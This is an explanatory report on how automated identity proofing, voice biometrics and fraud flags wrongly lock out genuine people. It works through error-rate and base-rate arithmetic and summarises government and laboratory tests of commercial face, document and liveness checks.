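# Locked out by automated identity checks: how identity verification, voice biometrics and fraud systems fail people, and how to give them recourse

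## How automated identity and fraud checks decide who gets in

Automated identity and fraud checks are software that banks, benefit agencies, health services and telephone companies use to decide whether a person is who they claim to be and whether their activity looks like fraud. Most people know them as a request for a selfie, a recorded voice asking for a passphrase, or a delayed payment. The rightful person usually gets through in seconds. A *lockout* happens when the software wrongly rejects or flags that person and they lose access to a service or to money as a result.

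"Checking identity" covers three jobs. *Identity proofing* establishes who a person is when they first apply, usually from documents, records and a selfie. *Authentication* checks at every login or call that a returning user is the person who enrolled. *Fraud monitoring* runs in the background throughout and produces *fraud flags*, which are automated judgments that a person, claim or transaction is suspicious. A flag may trigger a freeze. Someone can prove their identity beyond doubt and still have a payment stopped, because the fraud software is assessing the payment rather than their identity.

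Federal guidance lets American states check the identity of someone claiming unemployment benefit at three stages, according to *ID Verification*, a guide from the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group. A state can check before the claim enters its system, after filing but before the first payment, or after payments have begun, for instance because a bank has reported something odd. Once payments have begun, the state must keep paying unless it has evidence that gives a reasonable basis to suspect fraud. If it has that evidence, it may pause payments while the claimant proves who they are.

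The essential services at issue are money, benefits, health care and the telephone. A person who loses one of them for even a week may be unable to eat, pay rent, get treatment or call anyone about it. The telephone is included because the other services depend on it. Banks text passcodes to phones, and *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the proofing standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accepts a mobile phone account as evidence of identity. As an extreme example, *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports of refugees who scan their irises to receive food and cash.

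Institutions have good reasons to be strict. ABA Banking Journal (2026), an American trade magazine, describes a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a call from an AI-generated imitation of the company's CFO, and says banking voice fraud rose roughly 30 percent in 2025. During the pandemic, criminal groups used stolen identities to claim unemployment benefits, and in December 2020 Congress made identity verification a condition of the pandemic programmes. Identity fraud in regular unemployment benefits had been rare, NELP points out, but most states extended the checks to those claims too. Financial firms are also legally required to know their customers, to help combat money laundering and terrorist financing. *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes*, from the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards in that field, warns that criminals can use deepfakes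 to get round these checks.

### One online application

Suppose someone applies for unemployment benefit from a phone. Georgetown University researchers, whose late-2022 survey NELP summarises, found 22 state agencies using the same basic recipe of an uploaded identity document and a video selfie. The applicant types a name, date of birth, address and government number, which together should single out one person among everyone the agency serves. Then, under a process of the kind Temoshok and colleagues specify:

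1. The applicant photographs a driving licence or passport. The software captures the image live, so that nobody can submit an old or edited file, and looks for signs that a physical card is really there.
2. The document check tests whether the card is genuine. It examines the layout and security features, looks for tampering, and compares the barcode with the printed text. The standard allows this software to reject up to one genuine document in ten and to accept up to one forgery in ten.
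3. The applicant takes a selfie.
4. A face-matching algorithm compares the selfie with the portrait on the document.
5. A *liveness check* tests that a live person, and not a recording, photo or synthetic copy, is in front of the sensor. Fewer than 7 in 100 spoofing attempts may get past it. Other software looks for a virtual camera feeding in forged video.
6. The records check compares the applicant's details with those held by an issuing authority, such as a motor vehicle department, or by a regulated data company. It includes a search of death records. Many providers add fraud signals at this point: whether the phone number recently moved to a new device, how long the phone account has existed, whether the address is a virtual PO box.
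7. The provider puts the results together and enrols the applicant, refuses, or passes the case to a person.

The order of the steps varies (the NIST outline puts the records check before the selfie), but applicants generally have to pass all of them, so each step adds to the chance of an error. Honest people can fail simply because they have moved house, married, or bought a new phone. NELP reports that agencies and their vendors have rejected one birth certificate for having "too many folds to be real" and another for being handwritten, although every birth certificate in that state was handwritten when the claimant was born.

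The applicant may never learn which step went wrong. The standard by Temoshok and colleagues requires providers to stop failed applicants from working out which details matched the records, since a thief could otherwise correct stolen data one field at a time. The rule is sensible, but it also leaves honest applicants guessing. For such cases, the standard recommends but does not require a *trusted referee*, a trained agent who helps people who cannot pass the usual identity proofing process.

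### One phone call

*Voice biometrics* is authentication that compares a caller's voice with a stored model of the enrolled person's voice, so it begins with *enrolment*. *What is Voice ID?*, a customer guide from the Irish bank AIB, describes the usual sequence, in which the bank verifies the caller in the normal way, the caller repeats a set phrase, and the bank stores a voiceprint. Callers to Centrelink, Australia's benefits service, say their phrase three times, and those without a PIN then wait for an officer to finalise the enrolment, according to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*. Australian Government Architecture, a government technology catalogue, describes the stored *template* as a mathematical model of the features that distinguish one voice from another. HSBC excludes under-18s from enrolment because their voices are still changing, and *Voice ID*, its page for British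 customers, advises anyone who uses a speech synthesiser not to enrol.

On the next call the customer enters an account number and says the phrase. Some systems need no phrase. Ulster Bank's *Voice ID*, for example, works while the customer talks to staff. Software compares the new sample with the template and produces a *match score*. The *threshold* is the score at which a system switches from accepting to rejecting or, in fraud monitoring, from allowing to blocking. A cold, a cheap handset or a noisy street can push a genuine caller's score below the threshold.

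A *false rejection* occurs when the system refuses a genuine person, and a *false acceptance* when it lets an impostor through. Engineers call the corresponding error rates for the matching algorithm alone the *false non-match rate* and the *false match rate*. These rates exclude problems elsewhere in the system, such as a phone camera too poor to take a usable selfie.

Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also more customers, and the people who write standards clearly prefer to risk turning away customers. For one-to-one matching in identity proofing, Temoshok and colleagues permit one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one false non-match in 100. NIST's companion standard on authentication requires the same false match rate but only recommends keeping false non-matches under 5 percent, because a genuine user who fails can often try again or use another method. That is a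 fair argument for a strict threshold, provided the second attempt or the other method works.

The same NIST standard forbids voice comparison, and Woodruff and colleagues cite voice identification as an example of an ineffective mechanism for services that need high accuracy. The standard does not govern British banks, and Lloyds Bank still invites customers to enrol in *Voice ID*. NatWest also uses voice or face recognition, according to Identity Week's *NatWest to change biometric data rules for online banking users*. HSBC assures its British customers that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice". That assurance is less credible now, though the $25 million call fooled a person and not a voice biometric system.

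If the match fails, the caller must verify their identity with an older method. HSBC allows customers in the United Arab Emirates three attempts per call before an agent takes over, and suspends their Voice ID after several consecutive failures, according to its *Voice ID FAQs*.

The checks described so far are *one-to-one*, meaning that software compares one person with one record. A *one-to-many* search compares one person with a whole database, usually to find out whether an applicant has already enrolled under another name. A one-to-one check harms honest people when it fails to match them to their own record, whereas a database search harms them when it wrongly matches them to someone else, such as a twin or a stranger they resemble. Temoshok and colleagues allow a wrong match in no more than one search in 1,000, and they bar providers from refusing anyone because of a database match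 until a person has reviewed it.

### One payment

Fraud monitoring relies on circumstances rather than a face or voice. When a customer orders a payment, the bank's software looks at details such as the amount, payee, device, location and number of recent attempts. Using fixed rules or a score with thresholds, it then lets the payment through, holds it for an extra check or human review, or triggers an account freeze.

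*DRN-5690207*, a UK Financial Ombudsman Service decision, concerns a complaint against NatWest. On 25 March 2025 a customer, Mr V, rang to move slightly more than £20,000 to a savings account elsewhere. Telephone banking had a daily limit of £10,000, so he would have needed three transfers on three days. The adviser then noticed that the payee was new, which meant Mr V needed a one-time passcode, but he had no mobile phone. A later transfer went through after NatWest set him up with voice recognition, so in this case voice biometrics let a customer in. The passcode check was triggered by a simple rule about new payees rather than a sophisticated fraud score, but it is typical for an ordinary feature of an honest payment to trigger a second check that depends on a device.

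A customer who fails a selfie check may pass on a second try in better light, but retrying a payment flagged as possible fraud doesn't change what made it look suspicious. Repeated attempts can even count against the customer, because the software also monitors how often they happen.

### The four stages of a lockout

1. A check fails. The document software misreads a licence, a voice scores too low, or a payment trips a rule.
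2. Access stops. The institution refuses the application, ends the call, or freezes the money.
3. The fallback route fails. A *fallback route* is another way to prove identity after the first check fails.
4. Loss follows. The rent goes unpaid, a deadline passes, a prescription stays at the pharmacy.

Any system with a threshold will fail some people at the first stage, and most of those failures should cause little inconvenience. When customers of First Direct, a British telephone bank, complained that its voice system didn't recognise them, the bank explained its backup checks (MoneySavingExpert, *First Direct customers locked out of their bank accounts*, 2016). After two failed attempts on one call, the customer answered questions, perhaps about a recent purchase. A customer who couldn't answer them got a separate call from the bank or went to an HSBC branch.

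A customer who remembers the purchase loses two minutes, but one who doesn't needs a working phone and then, perhaps, a branch within reach. At HSBC, customers who want to enrol but have neither their security number nor the right answers have to take photo ID to a branch. If the complaints in Which?'s *Is your bank leaving you behind* are representative, phone and branch help is getting harder to reach. Members of the British consumer group describe longer waits on the phone and banks closing branches "in droves". Error rates don't reflect how long a customer is delayed, since losing two minutes and losing two weeks each count as one false rejection.

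Fallbacks also tend to fail for the same people as the original check. A customer whose phone has been stolen loses both the passcodes and the number for the call-back. Someone without a permanent address may lack both the photo ID needed to apply online and the papers needed to apply in person. When a system switches off biometric login after too many failures, NIST requires it to offer another factor, but only if the user already has one available.

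Customers who fail a fallback check can also lose access to other services. In the New Zealand Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026), an older customer, Georgia, rang her bank to discuss her statements, failed the identity questions, and lost her online banking. She said the adviser was hard to understand and nobody could have answered the first question. The ombudsman found that the bank had breached no duty, so a customer can be locked out even when no one is legally at fault.

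It can be hard to establish what harm a lockout caused. Miss P, a Santander customer with no mobile phone, could not use voice recognition on 3 April, two days before the British tax year ended, and she missed the chance to open a tax-free savings account. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6199715*, the ombudsman decided that the failed check had not caused her to miss out, because she had had the whole year to open the account, and approved £50 for her frustration. The ombudsman acknowledged that the alternatives for customers like her are "regrettably not as efficient".

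An *override* is a staff member's power to grant access despite a failed automated check, and it can end a lockout at the third stage. *Redress* means correcting a wrong decision and repairing the loss it caused, and it comes later, sometimes long after the rent was due.

### The kinds of evidence

A published error rate can be used to estimate how many people a check will refuse, but the estimate is only as good as the rate and the assumptions behind it. Laboratory tests measure those rates on people whose identity the testers already know. They are the best way to compare algorithms, or the same algorithm across age groups and skin tones, but volunteers seldom have a cracked camera or a benefit payment at stake. Field experiments are rare, but they can measure the losses a check causes by comparing places or people with and without it. Official records count blocked claims and frozen accounts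 in the thousands or millions, but in them a wrongly blocked person who gave up looks much like a fraudster who gave up. Complaints, rulings and interviews follow one person through all four stages and show where the fallback failed. They don't show how common the experience is, because nobody knows how many people in the same position never complained.

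## What the arithmetic of errors predicts

Simple arithmetic shows roughly how many honest people an identity check will refuse and how far to trust a fraud flag. Some of the inputs below are limits in published standards, and the rest are made-up numbers labelled as illustrations. A real system may do much better than its limit, so the results describe what the rules permit, not what happens at a particular bank or agency.

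### Errors add up along the chain

Suppose a system rejects 10 percent of genuine documents and 1 percent of genuine faces, the limits that Temoshok and colleagues set. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so failing one check doesn't change a person's chance of failing the other. An honest applicant then passes both with probability 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. The other 10.9 percent of honest applicants, or 109,000 in every million, fail on the first try. Providers have reason to care about these limits because certification criteria now exist for the 2025 NIST revision. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a certification body, has published them.

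Nearly all of the 10.9 percent comes from the document check. Halving the document error would spare eleven times as many people as halving the face-matching error. With only these two checks, it hardly matters whether the errors are independent. The total would be 10 percent if everyone who failed the face match also failed the document check, and 11 percent if nobody failed both.

It matters more when the applicant needs two documents. The second of the standard's three assurance levels accepts a single passport with a readable chip, but someone with only ordinary cards has to submit two pieces of evidence. If errors are independent, checking two photographed documents and one face match, each at its error limit, would reject 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 19.8 percent of genuine applicants. The figure could be as low as 10 percent if the same people fail on both documents, for example because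 of a scratched camera lens, or as high as 21 percent if different people fail each check.

None of these totals includes the liveness check, because the standard's biometric rules limit how many spoofing attempts may succeed but not how many live people the check may reject. On paper, a vendor could comply with software that rejects almost everyone. For forged video, providers must measure both kinds of error but have to give the agencies they serve only the rate of missed forgeries. A commenter on an earlier version of the standard (NIST, 2020) argued that nobody can set a limit on successful attacks without also setting one on false non-matches, and suggested 0.1 percent and 5 percent as reasonable limits. The 2025 text caps false non-matches in face matching, but that cap doesn't cover people whom the liveness check rejects. If a liveness check wrongly rejected 5 percent of people, for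 example, the 10.9 percent total would rise to 15.4 percent.

A limit also depends on who gets counted. The 10 percent covers only documents that the software manages to process, so it leaves out applicants whose cameras never produce a readable image. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies identity products, does count people whose selfies the software could never capture properly. It also measures whole transactions, which may contain several attempts. Its limit is accordingly looser, at 7 percent when the software compares a selfie with a photographed document. If 7 percent replaces the 1 percent, the chain rejects 16.3 percent. A 1 percent limit is not unusual for comparisons alone. The EU's border entry system has to stay below it, according to a comparison of standards by Marshalkin (2026) in *Position*.

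Database searches accumulate errors much faster. At one false match per 10,000 comparisons, the standard's limit for one-to-one checks, comparing an applicant with a million strangers would produce about 100 false matches. The standard has a separate limit for searches of one wrong result in 1,000, and meeting it with a database that size requires a rate of about one false match per billion comparisons. Predictions that assume errors are independent can be badly wrong. *BioBind* (2026), a paper on detecting duplicate enrolments, describes a test that compared people's photographs with those of 97 others, at a setting meant to give one false match per 1,000 comparisons. Independent errors would have produced a false duplicate in about 9 percent of searches, but the actual figure was 31 percent. The researchers had chosen the setting using a different collection of photographs, which may explain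 part of the gap. At a stricter setting, the rate fell to 1.1 percent, close to the prediction for that setting.

### The 25 percent rule

An acceptable average can hide much worse results for one group, so the standard requires that biometric performance for any demographic group be no more than 25 percent worse than for the population as a whole. Testers must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance. The 25 percent is relative, so if software wrongly rejects 0.6 percent of people overall, it may wrongly reject up to 0.75 percent of any one group. The same limit applies to false matches. Providers can't meet the rule by giving each group its own threshold.

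When the overall false non-match rate is at the 1 percent limit, the group rule allows a rate of 1.25 percent for the worst-off group. This raises that group's rejection rate for the document and face checks combined from 10.9 to 11.1 percent. The rule is tight, but it covers only biometrics. The document check is allowed ten times the error rate and has no group rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the software rejects 20 percent of genuine documents from recent immigrants while staying within the 10 percent limit overall. If the face check also wrongly rejected the permitted 1.25 percent, 21 percent of recent immigrants would fail at least one check, and the provider would still comply.

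Compliance is also hard to check. *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (2025) notes that an observed error rate can differ from the true one when the test data are too few or too uniform. Applying the rule to a group of 1,000 people means distinguishing 10 errors from 12.5, a gap that chance alone easily produces. Telling 1.25 percent from 1 percent with reasonable confidence takes roughly 10,000 people in each group. For selfie matching, the FIDO Alliance requires 25 test subjects at its lower level and 100 at its higher one, and its demographic evaluation is optional.

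### Retries help less than they seem to

The obvious remedy for a 10.9 percent failure rate is to let people try again. If the attempts were independent, three tries would leave 0.109³ = 0.13 percent of genuine applicants locked out, or about 1,300 per million.

But people usually fail for a reason, such as a worn licence, that is often still there when they try again. As an illustration, suppose 3 percent of applicants can never pass and everyone else fails at random. To keep the overall first-try failure rate at 10.9 percent, the other 97 percent must fail 8.14 percent of the time (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0814 = 0.109). After three tries, 3.05 percent of applicants still haven't passed (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0814³ = 0.0305), or about 30,500 people per million instead of 1,300. Anyone who measured only first attempts couldn't tell the two situations apart.

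The same numbers can be used to estimate when to stop asking for another selfie. In this illustration, 28 percent of people who have failed once can never pass. That share rises to 82 percent after two failures and 98 percent after three, so a third attempt mostly wastes the time of people who need another way to prove their identity.

Real failures cluster, though how much varies a lot. A presentation published by NIST describes fingerprint trials from about 2012 for Aadhaar, India's national identity system. On the better scanners, the system rejected 4.94 percent of genuine people who made one attempt with their best finger. Three attempts reduced that to 2.47 percent. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about 0.01 percent. These rates exclude the 1.87 percent of people who were classed as impossible to authenticate even with two fingers. *Nine Years of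 Pediatric Iris Recognition* (Venkataswamy, Imtiaz and Schuckers, 2025) followed 276 children and found the failures concentrated in 9.4 percent of them, who were persistently hard to photograph.

Ration shops in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh fit the pattern less well. *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) reports that 94,030 of 3.77 million ration cards failed authentication in the first half of December 2017. Only 5,264 cards failed in both November and December. That is about twice the 2,350 repeats expected by chance if the failure rate was the same in both months, but most of the cards that failed in December had not failed in November. An estimate that 3 percent of people are permanently excluded would therefore be far too high for that system, unless the people who always failed had stopped coming. A different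 member of the household may also have brought the card the second time.

### Rare fraud makes most flags wrong

Because fraud is uncommon, software that seems accurate can still flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones. Suppose 1 percent of a million benefit claims are fraudulent, and the software flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones. It catches 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims but also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 honest ones. About 85 percent of the 58,500 flagged claims are honest.

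The table keeps the software the same and changes only how common fraud is.

| Fraudulent share | Frauds flagged per million cases | Honest cases flagged per million cases | Share of flags that hit honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006% | 54 | 49,997 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 85% |
| 2.2% | 19,800 | 48,900 | 71% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 33% |

An honest claimant faces the same 5 percent risk in every row. The last column falls only because there are more frauds to catch. That column matters most to the employee who takes a blocked claimant's call, because it gives the odds that the caller is telling the truth. Those odds can change even when the software doesn't. When American states carried their pandemic identity checks over to regular unemployment claims, flags that had been mostly right could easily have become mostly wrong.

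The 2.2 percent row uses the British government's estimate of benefit fraud in 2025–26, from a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026* (2026). The estimate is a share of spending, not of claims, so it is only a rough guide. *Fraud and error in the benefit system*, from the Department for Work and Pensions, gives a larger figure of 3.2 percent, which also includes honest mistakes by claimants and officials.

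Payment fraud is much rarer. The 0.006 percent in the top row comes from Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). It is the share of card payments that were fraudulent in the first half of 2025, despite *strong customer authentication*, the European requirement for two independent proofs of identity. With fraud this rare, no bank could flag 5 percent of payments. A bank that caught 90 percent of fraud could flag only 54 honest payments in a million if at least half its flags had to be right.

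A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose a second check with the same accuracy examined the 58,500 flagged claims in the illustration. It would clear all but 2,475 of the honest claims, and honest people would make up 23 percent of the remaining flags. It would also clear 900 frauds that the first check had caught. A reviewer who sees only what the software saw, and tends to agree with it, will clear far fewer honest claims.

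### Whose losses count

Even if 85 percent of flags are wrong, the threshold may not be too strict, depending on what each kind of mistake costs. If the probability of fraud is *p*, a successful fraud costs *L*, and blocking an honest person costs *C*, then on average blocking saves *p* × *L* and costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. Blocking therefore pays when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a fraud costs the bank £1,000 and a wrongful block costs it £20 in staff time. The bank does best by blocking a payment whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 20 ÷ 1,020, or about 2 percent. If the calculation also includes £500 of harm to a wrongly blocked customer, perhaps from a missed rent payment and the fees that follow, the threshold rises to 520 ÷ 1,520, or about 34 percent, even though the payment is just as suspicious as before.

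The flags in the million-claim example fall between those two lines, since on average 15 percent of them are correct. With the same costs, blocking all 58,500 claims would stop £9 million of fraud and cost the institution only £990,000. But it would also cost honest claimants £24.75 million, which agencies don't include in their budgets.

A bank that ignores its customers' losses can also be too lax. In the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85 percent of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, mostly because of scams, according to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*. A bank that stood to lose only £150 of the £1,000 would have reason to block a payment only if the chance of fraud were above 20 ÷ 170, or about 12 percent. An institution that bears the whole fraud loss but little of the harm from a lockout, as a benefit agency often does, has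 the clearest incentive to be too strict.

A good fallback route also lowers the probability of fraud needed to justify a block. If it cuts the harm to a wrongly blocked customer from £500 to £5, that threshold drops to 2.4 percent, and blocking on fairly weak suspicion becomes defensible. An institution that wants strict checks therefore has a reason to spend money on the fallback route.

Applying this reasoning to voice biometrics requires the error rates at the threshold the bank actually uses. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) uses telephone banking to show how a badly chosen threshold can let in impostors or reject too many customers. It also notes that papers on speaker verification often report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal. A bank with a stricter threshold will reject a larger share of genuine callers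 than the equal error rate.

### Fraudsters respond to the checks

Fraudsters look for whatever the checks miss, but the calculations so far assume that the amount of fraud and the fraudsters' methods stay the same. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, while scams that manipulate the payer are increasing (EBA, 2025). If fraudsters adapted until the software in the million-claim example caught only 50 percent of them, it would still flag 49,500 honest people, and 91 percent of its flags would be wrong.

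Checks can also fail together by letting the same attacker through. If their errors are independent, a document check that accepts 10 percent of forgeries and a liveness check that accepts 7 percent of spoofs would together let through 0.7 percent of attackers. But Temoshok and colleagues warn that criminals use AI-generated images and video against both document checks and face matching. If the same tools defeat both checks, up to 7 percent of attackers could get through. That weakens the case for adding more automated checks of the same kind, since each one still adds false rejections.

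Deterrence is the best argument for strict checks. When a check scares a criminal off, no fraud appears in the statistics, so a very effective check can seem to do little except annoy honest people. Cyprus Mail reports that card fraud in Cyprus was three times as common in payments without strong authentication, though those payments may differ in other ways too.

In the illustration, the total cost with the check in place is £26.7 million, counting all £520 per wrongful block and £1 million from the 1,000 frauds that get past it. Removing the check would reduce the total to £10 million if the number of frauds stayed at 10,000, but would increase it if that number rose above about 26,700. An increase on that scale is plausible, given the wave of stolen-identity claims during the pandemic.

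A code posted to a verified address can deter attackers without a stricter face match. Temoshok and colleagues accept this as an alternative for applicants who fail the face comparison. They credit it with "reasonable deterrence against scaled, high-volume attacks", because an attacker has to wait for and intercept a letter for each stolen identity. A relative who opens the post can still defeat it. It works for an honest applicant with a cracked camera, though the letter may take some days, but not for someone with no fixed address.

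## Tests of face and document checks on genuine users

Products that only just met the limits in the NIST standard would turn away about 11 percent of honest applicants on the first try, counting the document check and face match together. Researchers tested five commercial products on nearly 4,000 Americans, and the best turned away 10.5 percent and the worst 53.1 percent. Good face-matching algorithms miss fewer than one genuine pair in a hundred in laboratory rankings, and most of the gap between that rate and the products' results comes from factors the rankings don't measure.

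### Stored photographs and people's own phones

NIST runs the best-known ranking, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers submit software, and NIST runs it on pairs of existing photographs, such as visa portraits, mugshots and pictures from border desks. It sets each algorithm's threshold to produce a chosen false match rate, then counts the pairs showing the same person that the software fails to match.

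The March 2026 round covered more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Iris ID's entry ranked 112th on border photographs, but it missed only 1.08 percent of genuine pairs when false matches were limited to one in a million. That limit is a hundred times stricter than the standard requires for identity proofing. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that modern systems can miss less than 1 percent of genuine pairs at the same limit, on the kinds of images governments use.

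The International Organization for Standardization calls a test on stored images a *technology evaluation*. It doesn't require anyone to hold a phone steady, fit all four corners of a licence into a frame, or pass a check that they are a live person. In a *scenario evaluation*, people use a complete system under roughly realistic conditions.

In the slides *Face Recognition* (2026), NIST scientist Patrick Grother says that a face search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the stored photo is not too old, and the new image falls within a "capture envelope" of acceptable pose, lighting, sharpness and so on. Twins, covered faces and deliberate attacks are further exceptions. A scenario evaluation shows how many people fall outside the envelope, and also includes errors from the document and liveness checks.

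### The General Services Administration study

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's sign-in service, Login.gov, studied whether remote identity checks shut some groups out. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. GSA recruited participants between August 2023 and April 2024 through local outreach, social media and survey panels, and 3,991 people completed the whole study. It aimed for equal representation of five racial and ethnic groups.

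Participants photographed their own identity cards and took selfies on their own phones, without supervision. They did this for five products in random order. The researchers hid the vendors' branding as far as they could and never told participants whether they had passed. They also reviewed every transaction by hand to remove fraud, so nearly every refusal they counted was a mistake. A product could refuse someone at any point, for example because the card photo was blurred or the liveness check failed.

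| Product (code name) | Average false rejection | Range treated as equal | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants and those with darker skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

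Four of the five products rejected a share of genuine users close to the 11 to 15 percent calculated earlier from the permitted limits and an assumed liveness error. Hedgehog had no outlying group, but it rejected more than half of all users.

The ranges in the table come from *bootstrapping*. The study compared 13 categories of sex, age, race and skin tone, enough that one will often look bad by chance. To account for this, the researchers drew a new sample of the same size from their participants, in which some people appeared more than once and others not at all. They recalculated the rejection rate in every category and noted the largest change from its original value. After 1,000 repetitions, they set the margin at a size that only 2.5 percent of those largest changes exceeded. A category counted as inequitable if its rejection rate differed from the product's average by more than the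 margin.

This makes false alarms rare, but it can also miss real differences. Marmot could have rejected 14.9 percent of one group, 42 percent more than its average, without being flagged. For Badger, the gap could have reached 55 percent. NIST's standard allows a gap of 25 percent, though that limit applies only to the biometric part. The group with the darkest skin tones had only 576 people, and Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger all came close to the upper bound for that group. The study therefore detected no inequality for Marmot and Badger, but it did not rule it out.

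The averages probably understate how often the public would fail. The study left out people who gave up partway, some of them for technical reasons, and those who finish five rounds of card photographs and selfies are likely to be good at it. But real applicants may take more care when money is at stake, and many can try again. The study did not test any fallback route, so its figures count failed checks rather than lockouts. It tested the product versions on sale in 2023 and 2024.

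The paper also did not report how many impostors each product let through, so Marmot may have been more accurate than its rivals or merely more lenient. Fatima and colleagues argue that an error rate above 10 percent has to be weighed against the alternatives. Enrolling in person is less convenient, and checking only a name, birth date and social security number invites fraud. These drawbacks are a good reason to keep remote checks, but they don't justify making remote checks the only option.

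The paper doesn't separate refusals by cause. In *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, GSA promised a fuller analysis in 2025, covering which step rejected the most people and whether newer or more expensive phones did better.

### Homeland Security's tests of each part

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests the three parts separately at a laboratory in Maryland. Its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally tested face-matching systems from 16 vendors on 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The laboratory chose the three phone models used. DHS set a minimum requirement and a stricter goal for each measure.

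Three Biometric Update articles report the RIVR results: *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* and *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. An *active* liveness check requires the user to do something, such as turn their head, while a *passive* one only analyses the image.

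| Part | Products | Results for genuine users |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | 7 | 4 rejected too many; rates ran from 0.6% to over 97% |
| Face match | 16 | 3 rejected over half; the best rejected under 0.1% |
| Active liveness check | 6 | 4 rejected more than the permitted 5% |
| Passive liveness check | 12 | 4 rejected more than the permitted 5% |

The document check was the weakest part, and products that refused more genuine cards did not reliably catch more forgeries. The product that refused more than 97 percent of genuine cards still accepted over 10 percent of forgeries, while the one that refused only 0.6 percent of genuine cards accepted 13.8 percent of forgeries. Only one product met the minimum requirement on every measure. Its maker, Microblink, reports a false rejection rate of 3.15 percent and a false acceptance rate of 0.88 percent, so a document check can stop most forgeries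 without refusing many genuine cards.

Ten of the 16 face-matching systems met every minimum requirement. But on the median system, an impostor demographically similar to the victim succeeded 11 times as often, and only seven systems kept these false matches to an acceptable level.

Eight of the 12 passive liveness checks met the 5 percent limit on rejecting genuine users, but only one of those, from the vendor Paravision, also stopped enough attacks. Paravision's check rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of genuine users and let through 1.7 percent of spoofs. One active check blocked every attack but rejected about 6 percent of genuine users.

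An earlier DHS round shows the trend only roughly, because the products and limits differed. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that 9 of 16 systems in that round missed fewer than 1 percent of genuine face pairs, while the worst matched none. The median active liveness check turned away 15 percent of genuine users.

The GSA study's percentages are now out of date, but its main finding, that the choice of vendor matters a great deal, still holds. At the rates measured in the rally, a system combining the best components, Microblink's document check and Paravision's face match and liveness check, would reject at most 3.7 percent of genuine users, about a third of Marmot's figure. But this is a laboratory result from three phone models and cards from two states, so a benefit agency can't use it to predict what will happen when claimants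 use whatever phone and card they have.

### Who fails at each step

In the earlier DHS round, results depended on which state had issued the card and which phone took the picture. Software that works well on California's licence may not recognise a rarer design. A worn card can fail because scratches and fading hide the print and security features that the software checks. These tests don't measure how often either problem occurs, because GSA did not separate errors by cause and the 2025 rally used only Maryland and California cards.

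The software has to find and crop the small portrait printed on the ID card before it can compare faces. This step accounted for 55 percent of the face-matching errors in the earlier round. Rotated portraits were a common problem, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*. Some systems still failed at this step in 2025, while taking the selfie caused no difficulty. An applicant whose "face match" fails may therefore keep retaking the selfie when they need to retake the photo of the card.

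Light and cameras matter more for selfies taken outside the laboratory. An old phone produces blurred or coarse images, and a dim room makes both problems worse. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains how poor photography can lead to unequal treatment: too little light loses detail in dark skin, too much washes out fair skin, and a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person changes the angle of the face.

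GSA had earlier blamed the algorithms' training data for the frequent rejection of Black users, according to Biometric Update's *GSA finds ‘bias’ in facial recognition errors, plans tests but no deployment*. The two explanations call for different remedies, since better instructions and lighting won't fix a badly trained algorithm. The GSA study offers some support for both. Each participant used their own phone for all five products, yet only Dingo exceeded the threshold for darker skin, which points to the software. Three others came close to it, which suggests the pictures also contributed.

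In the matching algorithm alone, false rejection rates vary less between groups than false match rates do. In 2019 NIST found that false rejection rates often varied by factors below 3, while false match rates often varied by factors of 10 to more than 100. People in groups with high false match rates, including West African, East African and East Asian people, are easier to impersonate, so lowering the match threshold for everyone would expose them most.

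Current face-matching software is much less likely than older software to fail because someone has grown a beard or aged a few years. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. The two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photographs, while those from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match. An institution that hasn't updated its software may still be rejecting people whom a newer version would recognise.

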